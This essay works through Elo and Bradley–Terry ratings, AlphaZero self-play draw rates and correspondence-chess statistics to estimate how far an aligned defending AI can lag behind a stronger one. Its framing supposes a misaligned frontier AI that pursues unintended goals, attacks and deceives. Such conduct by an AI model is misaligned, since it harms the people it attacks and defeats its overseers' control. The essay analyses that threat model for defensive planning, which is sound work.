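# What win rates in chess and Go show about how far a defending AI can lag behind a stronger one

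## The question, and how a rating gap becomes an expected score

An AI system is aligned when it pursues the goals that its developers and users intend, and misaligned when it pursues others. People who work on AI safety worry that somebody will build a misaligned system more capable than any other. A common hope is that aligned systems could defend against it, for example by guarding computer networks or catching its deceptions before they do damage. But the aligned systems may well be weaker, and then the tolerable lag matters. This is the largest lag in capability at which the weaker side still avoids defeat with an acceptable probability.

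People disagree about what such a defence would have to achieve. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether cheap AI models catch up with expensive ones, sets out two views. On the pessimistic view, a single misaligned system at the frontier is enough for catastrophe, whatever the other systems are like. On the optimistic view, defence adds up across many aligned systems, so their average is what matters. The size of a tolerable lag matters most to people who hold something like the optimistic view, because they are the ones relying on the defenders.

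No record exists of AI systems fighting each other thousands of times under known conditions. Chess and Go do have records like that, with players of every strength and programs whose makers know how much computing power went into them. So people reach for games. An argument from games then has to convert its units three times:

1. A lag in months or in computing power has to become a rating gap, which is a difference in playing strength.
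2. The rating gap has to become a result, meaning the share of the points that each side takes.
3. The result has to become survival. A defender needs to avoid defeat, and points per game are a different quantity.

Only the step from rating gap to result has a standard formula. People quote it a lot, often for more than it can bear.

### Strengths, odds and the Elo formula

Arpad Elo devised his rating system for the US Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960, and FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted it in 1970. Zermelo had published the underlying model in 1928, also for chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and it is now called the Bradley-Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this history.

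The model gives each player one positive number, the Bradley–Terry strength. The odds of A beating B are A's strength divided by B's. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the probability that A wins is

a / (a + b)

Fogelson and colleagues explain this with a lottery analogy that they credit to Toby Ord. Each player holds lottery tickets in proportion to their strength, and a random draw picks the winner. If A has ten tickets and B has one, A has a 10 in 11 chance of winning.

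The Elo rating is the same number on a logarithmic scale. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, give the conversion: the rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength. From there the usual formula is short work. Divide the top and bottom of the fraction by a, which gives

1 / (1 + b/a)

Now turn the conversion around. A's strength is 10 to the power of A's rating over 400, and likewise for B, so b/a equals 10^(−d/400), where d is A's rating minus B's. Substituting gives

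E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

E is the expected score, the average number of points per game when a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. In a game without draws it equals the probability of winning.

| Rating gap (Elo points) | Ratio of strengths | Stronger side's expected score | Weaker side's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% | 24% |
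| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% | 1% |

The 400 is a convention, and notes for the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), a course on chess data, reconstruct its origin. The US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of one class of player under an older, rougher system, and it was tempting to let a one-class gap mean a 75% score, or odds of 3 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.477, which is nearly one half, so a divisor of 400, twice the class width, gives the stronger player an expected score of 76% at a 200-point gap, close to the intended 75%.

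If the federation had picked 1,000 instead, the ratings would be different numbers but would give the same predictions. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) points out that adding a constant to everybody's rating also changes no predictions. A rating of 3,600 therefore carries no information on its own. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, and only for players linked by their results, either directly or through shared opponents.

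The strength ratio in the table has no ceiling, while the expected score can't pass 100%. Fogelson and colleagues build much of their argument on this difference. In a game without draws, a defender with strength 1,000 beats a reference player with strength 1 in 99.90% of games, and an attacker with strength 10,000 beats the same player in 99.99%. But when the two play each other, the attacker wins ten games for every one it loses. So two AI systems can look equal against a fixed opponent even when one is far behind the other.

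### Why rating gaps add, and when they don't

Ratings are logarithmic, so multiplying odds corresponds to adding rating gaps. If A beats B at odds of 10 to 1 and B beats C at the same odds, each gap is 400 points. A is then rated 800 points above C, and the model predicts that A beats C at odds of 100 to 1, even if the two have never played each other.

Statisticians call this transitivity of odds, which Good proposed in 1955. Hamilton and colleagues show that if odds multiply this way for every trio of players, the whole Bradley–Terry model follows. They also retell Jech's argument for why the assumption is natural. Suppose A and C can't meet, so each plays B. If A beats B and B beats C, that counts as a win for A over C. If both games go the other way, it counts as a win for C, and mixed results are discarded. If the odds are 10 to 1 for A against B and for B against C, A wins 100 of every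 121 pairs of games, C wins 1, and 20 are discarded, so the odds for A against C are 100 to 1.

Jech thought this was the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues reasonably call "a little bold". The argument relies on results against B to predict how A would do against C, but whatever A does to beat B may not work on C.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, give an example of three players who have a consistent order of strength but whom Elo ranks incorrectly. Player 1 narrowly beats both of the others, and player 2 beats player 3 by a wide margin. Suppose player 1 scores 55% against each opponent and player 2 scores 95% against player 3. If every pair plays equally often, player 1 averages 1.10 points from one game against each opponent, and player 2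 averages 1.40. Elo therefore rates player 2 highest and makes player 2 the favourite against player 1, even though player 1 wins that pairing.

Chess players seem to fit a single ranking reasonably well. Bertrand and colleagues analysed more than 4.7 million games between strong players on the website Lichess. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, their method recovered a ranking without cycles. The result was less clean for the video game StarCraft II. However, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites work that found cycles among Go programs and in human chess records, and the very strong Go program KataGo has lost to far weaker opponents.

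This matters for lag because large rating gaps are usually sums of smaller ones. Testers play opponents of similar strength against each other and add up the rating differences. They almost never play a top program against a beginner thousands of times to measure the beginner's score directly. A claim about a 1,500-point gap therefore depends mostly on the assumption that rating differences can be added.

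### What is true by construction

The statement that a 400-point gap gives the stronger player an expected score of 91% is closer to a definition than a finding about chess. The fitting procedure chooses the ratings that make the formula match the game results as closely as possible. If two players have only ever played each other, and one has taken 91% of the points, the procedure puts them 400 points apart, and the formula then converts that gap back into 91%.

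FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) reports that results in 53,305 tournaments from 2010 to 2014 did not follow the table of expected scores in the federation's handbook. In March 2024 the federation compressed the entire rating list so that scores would match the table, which changed players' ratings without any change in their skill.

We can test the Elo model by having it predict results for pairings that haven't happened yet. A hundred players have 4,950 possible pairings, and the model has to cover them all with a hundred ratings, one of which is arbitrary, so its predictions could be wrong. Sonas's *The Deloitte/FIDE Chess Rating Challenge* describes a contest that tested rating methods on their predictions. Entrants' methods had to predict chess results from 2010, and the rules forbade entrants to identify the players and look up the results.

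Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, ran the most thorough check of the Bradley–Terry model. They used eight sets of real results, including online chess with 185,000 players, online Go with 426,000, and Chatbot Arena, where people judge the answers of 129 language models. They fitted ratings on one part of the games, then added those ratings as extra information to a Bradley–Terry model of the other part. (For Chatbot Arena they used a variant of this test.) If the Bradley–Terry model were true, the added ratings would not improve the fit, because the difference between two players' strengths would already determine the odds. The ratings improved the fit in all eight datasets, by margins that chance would produce at most about once in a thousand tries.

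The model predicts rather well even though it is false. Tang and colleagues used several rating systems to forecast each next game in eight datasets. In seven of them, the system with the smallest error was one that gives each player a single skill rating, either Elo or its close relatives Glicko and TrueSkill. Richer systems that can represent cycles did best only for the card game Hearthstone. The main reason is that most people play too few games to estimate a richer model accurately. In simulations with many games per player, the richer systems did predict better when the results broke the Bradley–Terry assumptions.

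The good forecasts in that study are not very reassuring about large rating gaps. On its error measure, a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.693, and the best system for chess scored 0.631. A score that close to guessing 50% suggests that most of the games paired players of similar strength, so the forecasts are mainly evidence about modest gaps.

For large gaps the evidence is thinner, and it leans towards the weaker side doing better than the formula predicts. Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, quotes Jeff Sonas, a chess statistician who advises FIDE, on 199 games from January 2022 to April 2023. In these games players rated 2600 to 2799 met opponents rated below 2000. The favourites took 192 points, or 96.5%. Under the formula they should have dropped about six points if every gap had been only just over 600, and about two if every gap had been 800. They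 dropped seven. (FIDE's own table follows a slightly different curve, on which a 750-point gap means an expected score of 100%.)

Seven points is a small number to build on, and the ratings also reflect changes in FIDE's rules. When calculating ratings, FIDE counted any gap above 400 points as 400, but since October 2025 it no longer does so for players rated 2650 or higher. Still, the far end of the curve matters because it covers badly outmatched defenders. If the favourite's expected score is 96.5% instead of 99%, the favourite loses little, but the defender's expected score is 3.5% instead of 1%, three and a half times as high.

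Part of the overestimate comes from uncertainty about the ratings rather than anything about chess. A 2018 blog post, *do you want to know a secret*, explains that the curve flattens as the favourite's lead grows, so errors in the two directions don't cancel. Suppose a list shows a gap of 400 points, but the true gap is equally likely to be 200 or 600. The expected scores are then 76% and 97%, which average to 86%, whereas the formula gives 91% for a gap of 400. Estimates of the gap between two AI systems will be much rougher than a chess rating, so this correction should be larger for them. On average, it raises the defender's expected score.

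### Expected score and the chance of not losing

Glickman (2025) explains in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* that the Elo system treats a draw as half a win plus half a loss and does not model how often draws occur. The expected score is the probability of winning plus half the probability of drawing. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo call it "points expectation" so that people don't mistake it for a win probability. The two are easy to confuse. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* introduces a 400-point lead as making a player ten times more likely to win, which is true only if there are no draws.

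Here are two matches in which the stronger side has an expected score of 75%.

| | Stronger side wins | Draws | Weaker side wins | Weaker side avoids defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with many draws | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Match without draws | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |

A player who draws half its games and loses the rest scores 25%, the same as a player who wins a quarter and loses the rest. Both records correspond to a rating gap of about 190 points, so the gap alone doesn't distinguish them. A defender that only has to avoid losing survives half its games with the first record and a quarter with the second. Its chance of surviving ten games in a row is about one in a thousand with the first and one in a million with the second. But if the defender needs an actual win, perhaps because the attacker will keep coming until something disables it, the second record is better, because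 the first contains no wins.

The weaker side's expected score sets a range for how often it avoids defeat. If it never draws, the share of games in which it avoids defeat equals its expected score. If all its points come from draws, the share is twice that. The range is 9% to 18% of games at a 400-point gap, and 1% to 2% at 800 points. For two equal players, it is 50% to 100%.

So once the rating gap is fixed, draws can at most double a weaker defender's chances. They have a bigger effect by keeping the gap itself small. Suppose two sides draw 90 games in 100 and the stronger side wins the other ten. The stronger side's expected score is 55%, which corresponds to a gap of 35 points, however much more skill or computing power it has. The weaker side survives nine games in ten. This could happen in chess, where draws become more common as players get stronger. Glickman estimates that about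 95% of games are drawn among the top players of correspondence chess, who are allowed to consult engines.

### From a lag to a rating gap

No general formula turns months or computing power into rating points. Somebody has to measure the exchange rate, game by game.

Neumann and Gros did so for two small games, Connect Four and Pentago. They used AlphaZero, in which a program learns a board game by playing against itself and a neural network guides its search. They trained more than 2,000 agents across the two games, varying the network size and the amount of training compute, and rated them by playing them against each other. In both games, the Bradley–Terry strength of the best agents at each level of training compute grew in proportion to that compute raised to the power 0.55. An agent with ten times its opponent's training compute is therefore rated 220 points higher and has an expected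 score of 78%. The trend stops near perfect play, where extra compute no longer makes agents stronger.

An exchange rate like that makes it possible to convert a lag in time into an expected score. As an illustration, if the compute behind the leading system quadruples every year, a defender one year behind has a quarter of the attacker's compute. With an exponent of 0.55, that is a rating gap of 132 points, which gives the attacker an expected score of 68% and the defender 32%. The defender then avoids defeat in 32% to 64% of games, depending on how common draws are. With an exponent of 1, the same lag gives a gap of 241 points, and the defender's expected score falls to 20%. The lag is one year in both cases, so the Elo formula alone can't determine how many months of lag are tolerable.

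The step from rating points to survival is less well supported, because nobody has measured how one converts to the other. A single rating for each side may not even be enough to predict survival. Fogelson and colleagues note that offence and defence need not fall on the same scale: a model slightly better at finding software vulnerabilities may help attackers, while a different model better at writing patches or spotting intrusions may help defenders, and the outcome depends on how the two abilities interact.

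## AlphaZero against itself: why strong chess ends in draws

When a program plays a copy of itself, the rating gap is zero, so self-play isolates the effect of skill on draws. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues collected such games while looking for rule changes that would lead to fewer draws in chess. They trained AlphaZero from scratch on classical chess and on nine variants, each with one small change to the rules. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, helped them judge the games.

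### Sixty times the thinking time

For each set of rules, AlphaZero played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 games at one minute per move. These are the results for classical chess:

| Time per move | White wins | Draws | Black wins | White's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 7.7% | 88.2% | 4.1% | 51.8% |
| 1 minute | 1.8% | 97.9% | 0.3% | 50.8% |

When AlphaZero played itself with one minute per move instead of one second, decisive games fell from about 12 in 100 to about 2 in 100. White's advantage from moving first also shrank. White scored 54.1% at the end of training, when the program still chose some moves at random, 51.8% at one second per move, and 50.8% at one minute.

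AlphaZero plays almost the same moves whenever it gets the same position and the same thinking time, so without added randomness the 10,000 games would have been nearly identical. Tomašev and colleagues therefore picked each of the first 20 plies (a ply is one move by one player) at random, favouring the moves that AlphaZero's search had examined most often. After that, AlphaZero always played its top choice. Because some games began with second-best moves, the figures probably understate how often AlphaZero would draw if it always played its favourite opening.

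### Why a win needs an error

Under perfect play, every chess position is either a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Most experts believe the starting position is a draw, but nobody has proved it. The self-play games fit this belief, since more thinking time raised the draw rate under all ten sets of rules.

Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. A checkers player who never errs therefore can't lose, no matter how much skill or computing power the opponent has. But more skill produces more draws only if the game's starting position is a draw under perfect play. In Connect Four, the first player can force a win by opening in the centre column, so even a perfect player who moves second loses to a perfect opponent.

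If the starting position in chess is a draw, a player can win only if the opponent makes an error. Most errors aren't big enough to lose the game, because careful defence can still hold the worse position that results. Losing takes one large error or several small ones.

Stockfish, a free chess engine, has an evaluation scale that gives an idea of how wide this margin is. Its developers set the scale so that an evaluation of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, while 0.0 means an almost certain draw. They refitted the scale on 1 September 2026 using about two million games between near-equal versions of Stockfish. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reproduces the results, including a spread of 0.199, which fixes how steeply the curve rises. The chance of winning from an evaluation of x is

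1 / (1 + e^((1 − x) / 0.199))

| Evaluation for the better side | Better side wins | Draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 92.4% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 92.5% | 7.5% |

Suppose a defender starts level and makes three errors, each setting it back half a point on this scale. The first raises its chance of losing from 0.7% to 7.5%, the second to 50% and the third to 92.5%. The first error adds little to the chance of losing, but on this scale it takes the defender halfway to a 50% chance of losing.

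White's first-move advantage is well inside the margin. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (Qi, 2026) gives Stockfish's evaluation of the starting position as 0.22 to 0.25 in White's favour. On the curve above, White would win 2% or 3% of games at that evaluation and draw nearly all the rest, which is close to AlphaZero's results against itself at one minute per move.

### From error rates to draw rates

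A short calculation shows what happens as players improve. Let e be the chance that one side makes a decisive error at some point in a game, meaning an error that crosses the margin. Assume that both sides have the same e, that their errors are independent, and that nobody who gets a winning position lets it slip. The game is a draw only if neither side makes a decisive error, so the draw rate is

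(1 − e)²

| Chance of a decisive error, per side and game | Draw rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 5% | 90% |
| 2% | 96% |
| 1% | 98% |

The draw rate saturates as players get better, so further improvement barely changes the results. Halving the error rate from 50% to 25% adds 31 percentage points to the draw rate, but halving it from 2% to 1% adds only two.

The same formula also gives the error rate from the draw rate. At one second per move, AlphaZero drew 88.2% of its games against itself, which implies that each side made a decisive error in 6.1% of games. At one minute per move, it drew 97.9%, which implies an error rate of 1.1%. Sixty times the thinking time therefore cut decisive errors by a factor of about six. Only 21 of the slow games were decisive, so from sampling error alone, the true factor could be anywhere from about four to nine.

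*Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later journal article on the same experiment, reports a median length of 68 moves for the slow classical games. If the fast games were about as long, AlphaZero made roughly one decisive error every 1,100 moves when it had one second per move, and one every 6,400 when it had one minute.

Human results suggest the same but are harder to interpret. Qi puts the draw rate at around 65–75% among elite players and 95% among top engines. But humans can agree to a draw while the game is still undecided, so their draw rate partly reflects what they want from the game. In Qi's sample of games from March 2026, players rated 2700 or above drew less than elite players usually do. Qi attributes this partly to the Candidates Tournament, where a win was worth much more than a draw.

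### How much depends on the rules

The nine variants show how much the draw rate can vary without any deliberate change in skill. Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero the same way for each variant and assumed the resulting programs were about equally strong, but they had no outside opponents to test this against. The percentages below come from the counts in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*.

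| Variant | Change to the rules | Draws at 1 second | Draws at 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torpedo | Pawns may advance two squares from anywhere | 71.9% | 89.4% |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may also advance two squares from the third rank | 81.0% | 96.4% |
| No-castling | No castling | 84.4% | 96.8% |
| Stalemate=win | Stalemating the opponent wins | 86.1% | 97.1% |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | 87.8% | 98.1% |
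| Classical | None | 88.2% | 97.9% |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may also move sideways | 88.2% | 98.0% |
| Pawn one square | Pawns may never advance two squares | 88.9% | 98.8% |
| No-castling (10) | No castling in the first ten moves | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Pawn-back | Pawns may also retreat one square | 91.6% | 99.0% |

Torpedo chess has about the same draw rate at one minute per move as classical chess has at one second, so the rule change roughly offsets the effect of sixty times the thinking time. Faster pawns make attacks more dangerous and give each side more moves to consider. Pawn-back chess has the most draws at both speeds. It lets pawns retreat, which helps defenders cover weak squares.

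At one minute per move, most of the other variants differ from classical chess by about ten draws in a thousand games or fewer, which is weak evidence on its own. For each of the four most decisive variants, the journal article estimates a probability of at least 99.9% that the variant really has fewer draws than classical chess at one second per move. At one minute, the estimate is at least 87%.

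The stalemate rule, which makes the game a draw when the player to move has no legal move but isn't in check, helps a defender little. Counting stalemate as a win for the other side lowered the draw rate by only 2.1 percentage points at one second and 0.8 at one minute. Kramnik's explanation is that a good defender can almost always hold without it. Repetition may matter more. Qi tested a rule under which White loses by completing a threefold repetition, and reports a meaningfully lower draw rate when Stockfish played itself.

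Skill still strongly affects how many games are decisive within each variant. In the first No-castling tournament, held in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of the games between human players were decisive, compared with 3.2% when AlphaZero played itself at one minute per move.

The starting position also affects the draw rate. Tomašev and colleagues had AlphaZero play 1,000 games at one second per move from each of four openings that experts consider slightly inferior. In classical chess the draw rate fell to between 70% and 78%. Engine testers deliberately use biased openings to reduce draws in the same way. In the King's Gambit, where White offers a pawn on the second move, Black won 23% of the games and White 6%. With longer thinking times, most King's Gambit games still ended in draws, so White's disadvantage appears to be small enough to still allow a draw.

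A rule change seems to turn the Chigorin Defence, in which Black brings out a knight on the second move, from a holdable opening into a lost one. Under classical rules, AlphaZero drew 78% of these games. When pawns could also move sideways, White won 72%, and in a smaller sample at one minute per move, White won every game. Better play by both sides helps a defender only when the position can be held. Black's position here was apparently already lost, so the more accurate play that came with extra thinking time made the result more lopsided.

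### Weak engines and a pattern that did not repeat

AlphaZero was already very strong at one second per move. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) studied much weaker play in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*. They had Stockfish play 17,400 games against itself at 10 milliseconds per move, using an option that makes it search less deeply and sometimes choose a worse move at random. They used three strength settings with nominal Elo ratings of 1320, 2000 and 2500, but treated these ratings only as labels.

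The draw rate rose with strength, from 1.1% to 12.8% to 16.2%. White's wins fell from 51.0% to 42.4% of the games in which its first move was fixed. White's expected score fell only slightly, from an estimated 53.4% to 51.8%. Draws replaced wins for both colours, as the error-and-margin account predicts.

Flick and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 1,800 new games, and the pattern changed:

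| Nominal setting | Draws, original games | Draws, repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1320 | 1.1% | 18.8% |
| 2000 | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| 2500 | 16.2% | 24.2% |

The original games ran on a shared server, and the repeat ran on a laptop with a newly written program to manage the games. Either change could explain the difference in results. A further run on a cloud processor, using the new program, came within 4.2 percentage points of the laptop's results. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the new program caused the difference rather than the hardware.

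In the repeat, 35 of the 113 draws at the lowest setting were games that the program stopped after 300 plies, and another 22 ended when the same position had occurred five times. The engine received only the current position on each move, so it couldn't detect repetition. In some of these games, one side may have had a winning position but failed to win. The calculation above assumed that a player with a winning position always goes on to win, which is reasonable for AlphaZero but much less so for a deliberately weakened engine. A high draw rate therefore doesn't prove good defence, since among weak players it can also come from bad attacking.

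### What self-play leaves out

All of these draw rates are for equal opponents, while a lagging defender faces a stronger one. A stronger opponent sets harder problems and is better at exploiting small errors, so the defender's error rate rises. If the error rates worked out for AlphaZero stayed the same against any opponent, a copy with one second per move would lose only about 6% of its games to a copy with one minute, but the real figure is probably much higher.

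Flick and colleagues matched their settings against each other, and the strongest played the weakest 400 times, winning 369 games, drawing 13 and losing 18. The weaker side avoided defeat in 8% of the games. Only 3% were draws, although in the repeat each setting had drawn about a fifth or a quarter of its games against itself. The middle setting did better than the strongest against the weakest, winning all 200 games, so the three settings don't fit on a single Elo scale.

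Qi's experiments with full-strength Stockfish are more encouraging for a defender. In some of them, one side searched two plies deeper than the other and won far more often. Its dominance weakened as both sides searched deeper, even though the difference stayed at two plies. A fixed lag seems to hurt the weaker side less as both sides approach the level at which decisive errors become rare.

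## Correspondence chess: how much a skill gap shows when most games are drawn

Correspondence players send each other their moves, now mostly through a web server, and have days to think about each one. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) runs the game worldwide. Its current rules give each player 50 days for every ten moves in a standard server game (ICCF, 2026), so a 40-move game can last more than a year. Rated events must allow computers, so a player can leave a chess engine running on a position for a week before deciding whether to trust it.

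The rules also remove most errors near the end of a game. Once seven or fewer pieces remain, a player can claim a win or a draw from a tablebase, a database of the results of perfect play for every such position. All this makes correspondence chess about as close to error-free as human competition gets. Correspondence records also include many games between players of different strength, unlike AlphaZero's games against itself, which were always between equals.

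### Why Elo could not separate the top players

Glickman estimated from 392,658 ICCF games played from 2016 to 2022 that top correspondence players draw about 95% of their games. ICCF's old Elo-based ratings did not distinguish between these players, because of how Elo handles draws. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual score and the expected score. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has to score 91% to keep that lead. But if 95 games in 100 are draws, the most anybody can score is 52.5%, so the higher-rated player's lead shrinks to about 17 points.

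A draw between players with similar ratings barely changes those ratings, and Glickman said in Harvard Gazette's *Breaking chess's rating stalemate* (2026) that this was why top players' ratings hardly moved. Austin Lockwood, ICCF's services director, blamed engines and said strong players struggle to find wins "even against a relatively weaker player". ICCF asked Glickman for a new rating system in 2021 and adopted it in 2023.

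### A model in which stronger players draw more

Glickman's model gives each of the three possible results a weight. It first puts the ratings on a more convenient scale. A player's θ is the rating minus 1500, divided by 173.7, so a player rated 1500 has a θ of 0 and a gap of 400 points is a difference of 2.3. Leaving out the advantage of playing White, the weights for a game between players i and j are:

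- i wins: exp(θi)
- j wins: exp(θj)
- draw: exp(β0 + (1 + β1) × the mean of θi and θj)

The probability of each result is its weight divided by the sum of all three.

Without the third weight, this is the Bradley–Terry model, with exp(θ) as a player's strength. The ratio of i's wins to j's wins therefore depends only on the rating gap, and a 400-point gap means a ratio of 10 to 1 at every level. β0 sets the draw rate between two players rated 1500, and β1 sets how that rate changes with strength. If β1 were zero, the draw weight for two equal players would grow exactly as fast as their winning weights, so equally matched beginners would draw as often as equally matched masters. When β1 is positive, the draw weight grows faster, so stronger players draw more often.

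The model fitted to the ICCF games gives a draw rate of 41.6% for two players rated 1500 and 95.0% for two players rated 2500. These rates imply a β0 of about 0.354 and a β1 of about 0.570.

When a player rated 1900 faces one rated 1500, the winning weights are 10 and 1. The mean θ is 1.15, so the draw weight is exp(0.354 + 1.570 × 1.15), or about 8.7. The weights add up to 19.7, so the stronger player wins 10/19.7, or 51%, of the games.

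For a 2900 player against a 2500 player, we can divide every weight by the weaker player's winning weight without changing the probabilities. The winning weights are again 10 and 1, but the draw weight is now about 232.

| Pairing | Stronger side wins | Draws | Weaker side wins | Stronger side's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 against 1500 | 51% | 44% | 5% | 73% |
| 2900 against 2500 | 4.1% | 95.5% | 0.4% | 52% |

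Both rows have the same rating gap and the same ratio of wins to losses, but the weaker side avoids defeat in 49% of games in the first row and 96% in the second.

These ratings are on Glickman's scale, where the gap fixes the ratio of wins to losses, and the score then depends on how many games are drawn. On the ordinary Elo scale, a 400-point gap means an expected score of 91%. Converting the scores in the table into ordinary Elo gaps gives about 172 points for the first pairing and 13 for the second. So the Elo gap between two very strong players can be small even when one beats the other far more often than it loses.

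A 400-point gap starting at 1500 equals one starting at 2500 partly by definition, because the model assigns equal gaps to equal ratios of wins to losses. We can't infer from the ratings whether a player at 2500 needs as much extra skill or computing power to gain 400 points as a player at 1500 does.

### How far to trust the 4%

The second pairing is an extrapolation, and its result changes a lot with the parameters. The rating algorithm described in ICCF (2025) uses less extreme parameters than the fitted ones. They give a draw rate of 60% for two players rated 1500 and 80% for two rated 2500. The federation notes that top players actually draw more often than that, but it uses the lower rate because some highly rated players may draw less often than their peers, and because a lower assumed draw rate gives the opponent's rating more weight when the system updates a player's own.

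Those reasons make sense for a federation running a rating list, but they don't make 80% a better estimate of the draw rate. With the softer values, the 2900 player wins 24% of games against the 2500 player, draws 74% and loses 2%. The defender is almost six times as likely to lose as with the fitted values.

Another reason to suspect that 4.1% is too favorable to the defender is that, with the fitted values, a 2500-rated player draws slightly more often against a 2900-rated opponent (95.5%) than against an equal one (95.0%). This happens because the draw weight depends on the two players' average strength, which a stronger opponent raises.

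Ordinary tournament games don't follow that pattern. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, analysed 3.9 million over-the-board games played between March 2015 and November 2023. Before the Covid pandemic, equally rated players drew more often the stronger they were, with draws in about 27% of games at a rating of 1700 and 40% at 2300. But players rated 2200 drew about 35% of games against equals and only about 29% against opponents rated 2400. (These are FIDE ratings, which don't correspond to ICCF's.) Correspondence players have engines to help them hold difficult positions, so their draw rate may fall less against a stronger opponent, but it would be surprising if it rose.

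### Twenty games instead of one

Even if we accept the 4.1% chance of losing, it applies to a single game, and a defender may have to survive many contests. If the games are independent, the chance of getting through 20 without a loss is 0.959^20, or 43%, so the defender has a 57% chance of losing at least once.

The table gives the chance of at least one loss for a player rated 2500. The first two result columns use the fitted values, and the last uses ICCF's softer values.

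| Games | Against 2500, fitted values | Against 2900, fitted values | Against 2900, softer values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 4.1% | 24% |
| 10 | 22% | 34% | 94% |
| 20 | 40% | 57% | 99.6% |
| 50 | 72% | 88% | Over 99.9% |

With the fitted values, the number of games matters more than the opponent's strength. Draws delay a loss but don't rule it out, so even a defender with no lag has a 40% chance of losing at least one of 20 games. On average, the first loss comes in about the 24th game against the 2900 player and about the 40th against an equal.

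For a 90% chance of getting through 20 games without a loss, the defender's chance of losing each game could be at most about 0.5%, roughly an eighth of the 4.1%. A chess player can lose one game in 20 and still have a good year, but a defending AI needs to go unbeaten if a single successful attack would be catastrophic.

The calculation assumes that neither side learns anything from the draws. An attacker that studied the drawn games for weaknesses could raise its chances of winning later games, and a defender that found and fixed those weaknesses first could lower the attacker's chances.

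### When both sides use the same engine

Draws affect how much of a rating gap shows, but engines can also shrink the gap itself. Two players who always copied the first choice of the same engine, running on the same hardware, would be equally strong even if one was a grandmaster and the other a beginner. In practice, players still choose which lines to examine and when to overrule the engine, which leaves some room for skill.

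A defending AI might narrow its lag in the same way if it could use its attacker's tools. Correspondence chess lets both sides use engines, but an attacker might not share its best tools, and if only the attacker had them, they would widen the gap.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove's games offer some evidence on what happens when everybody gets a better tool at once. In September 2020, Stockfish's developers released version 12, the first to evaluate positions with a neural network. It was roughly 130 Elo points stronger than its predecessor in games between engines. Over-the-board players can't consult an engine during a game, but they can prepare with one. Ben-Moshe and Genesove found that the draw rate rose from about 24% in games before March 2020 to about 28% in games from September 2021 onwards.

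The rise doesn't seem to come from a change in who was playing. With players' ratings held constant, draws became 4.3 percentage points more common on average. Among pairs who had met in both periods with the same colours, the increase was still about four points. Before the pandemic, the draw rate had risen by only about 0.2 points a year, so the increase wasn't the continuation of an old trend either.

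Meanwhile, the ratings hardly changed, and the median even slipped from 1951 to 1928. That is what one would expect if everybody improved together, because ratings only record differences between players. To measure the change in another way, Ben-Moshe and Genesove looked for the older rating at which players used to get the newer results:

| Rating after the pandemic | Rating before it with similar results | Difference |
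|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 1906 | 206 |
| 2000 | 2144 | 144 |
| 2300 | 2382 | 82 |

On this measure, lower-rated players gained more. A 100-point rating gap after the pandemic represents about the same difference in strength as a 79-point gap before it.

The weaker player benefited. For two players 200 points apart whose ratings average 2000, the stronger one's chance of winning fell by 5.2 percentage points, while the chance of a draw rose by 4.7 points and the weaker one's chance of winning rose by half a point. The weaker player now avoided defeat in about 47% of games, up from about 42%.

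However, the evidence that the gap narrowed is weaker than the evidence that draws increased. Among pairs who met in both periods, the stronger player's expected score at this gap fell by less than one percentage point, compared with almost three in the full set of games. Draws among these pairs still rose by about four percentage points overall, so they must have replaced wins by both sides in roughly equal numbers. The weaker player also lost less often, but the stronger player's lead in points barely shrank. Much of the old gap could still exist but be harder to see because more games are drawn, as in Glickman's model.

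It's also uncertain whether Stockfish caused any of this. Ben-Moshe and Genesove had only the results of the games, not the moves or any record of who had prepared with an engine. The new version came out in the middle of the pandemic, when over-the-board chess had largely stopped. Players may have come back with different openings or less appetite for risk for reasons unrelated to Stockfish. Those who came back may also have differed from those who didn't.

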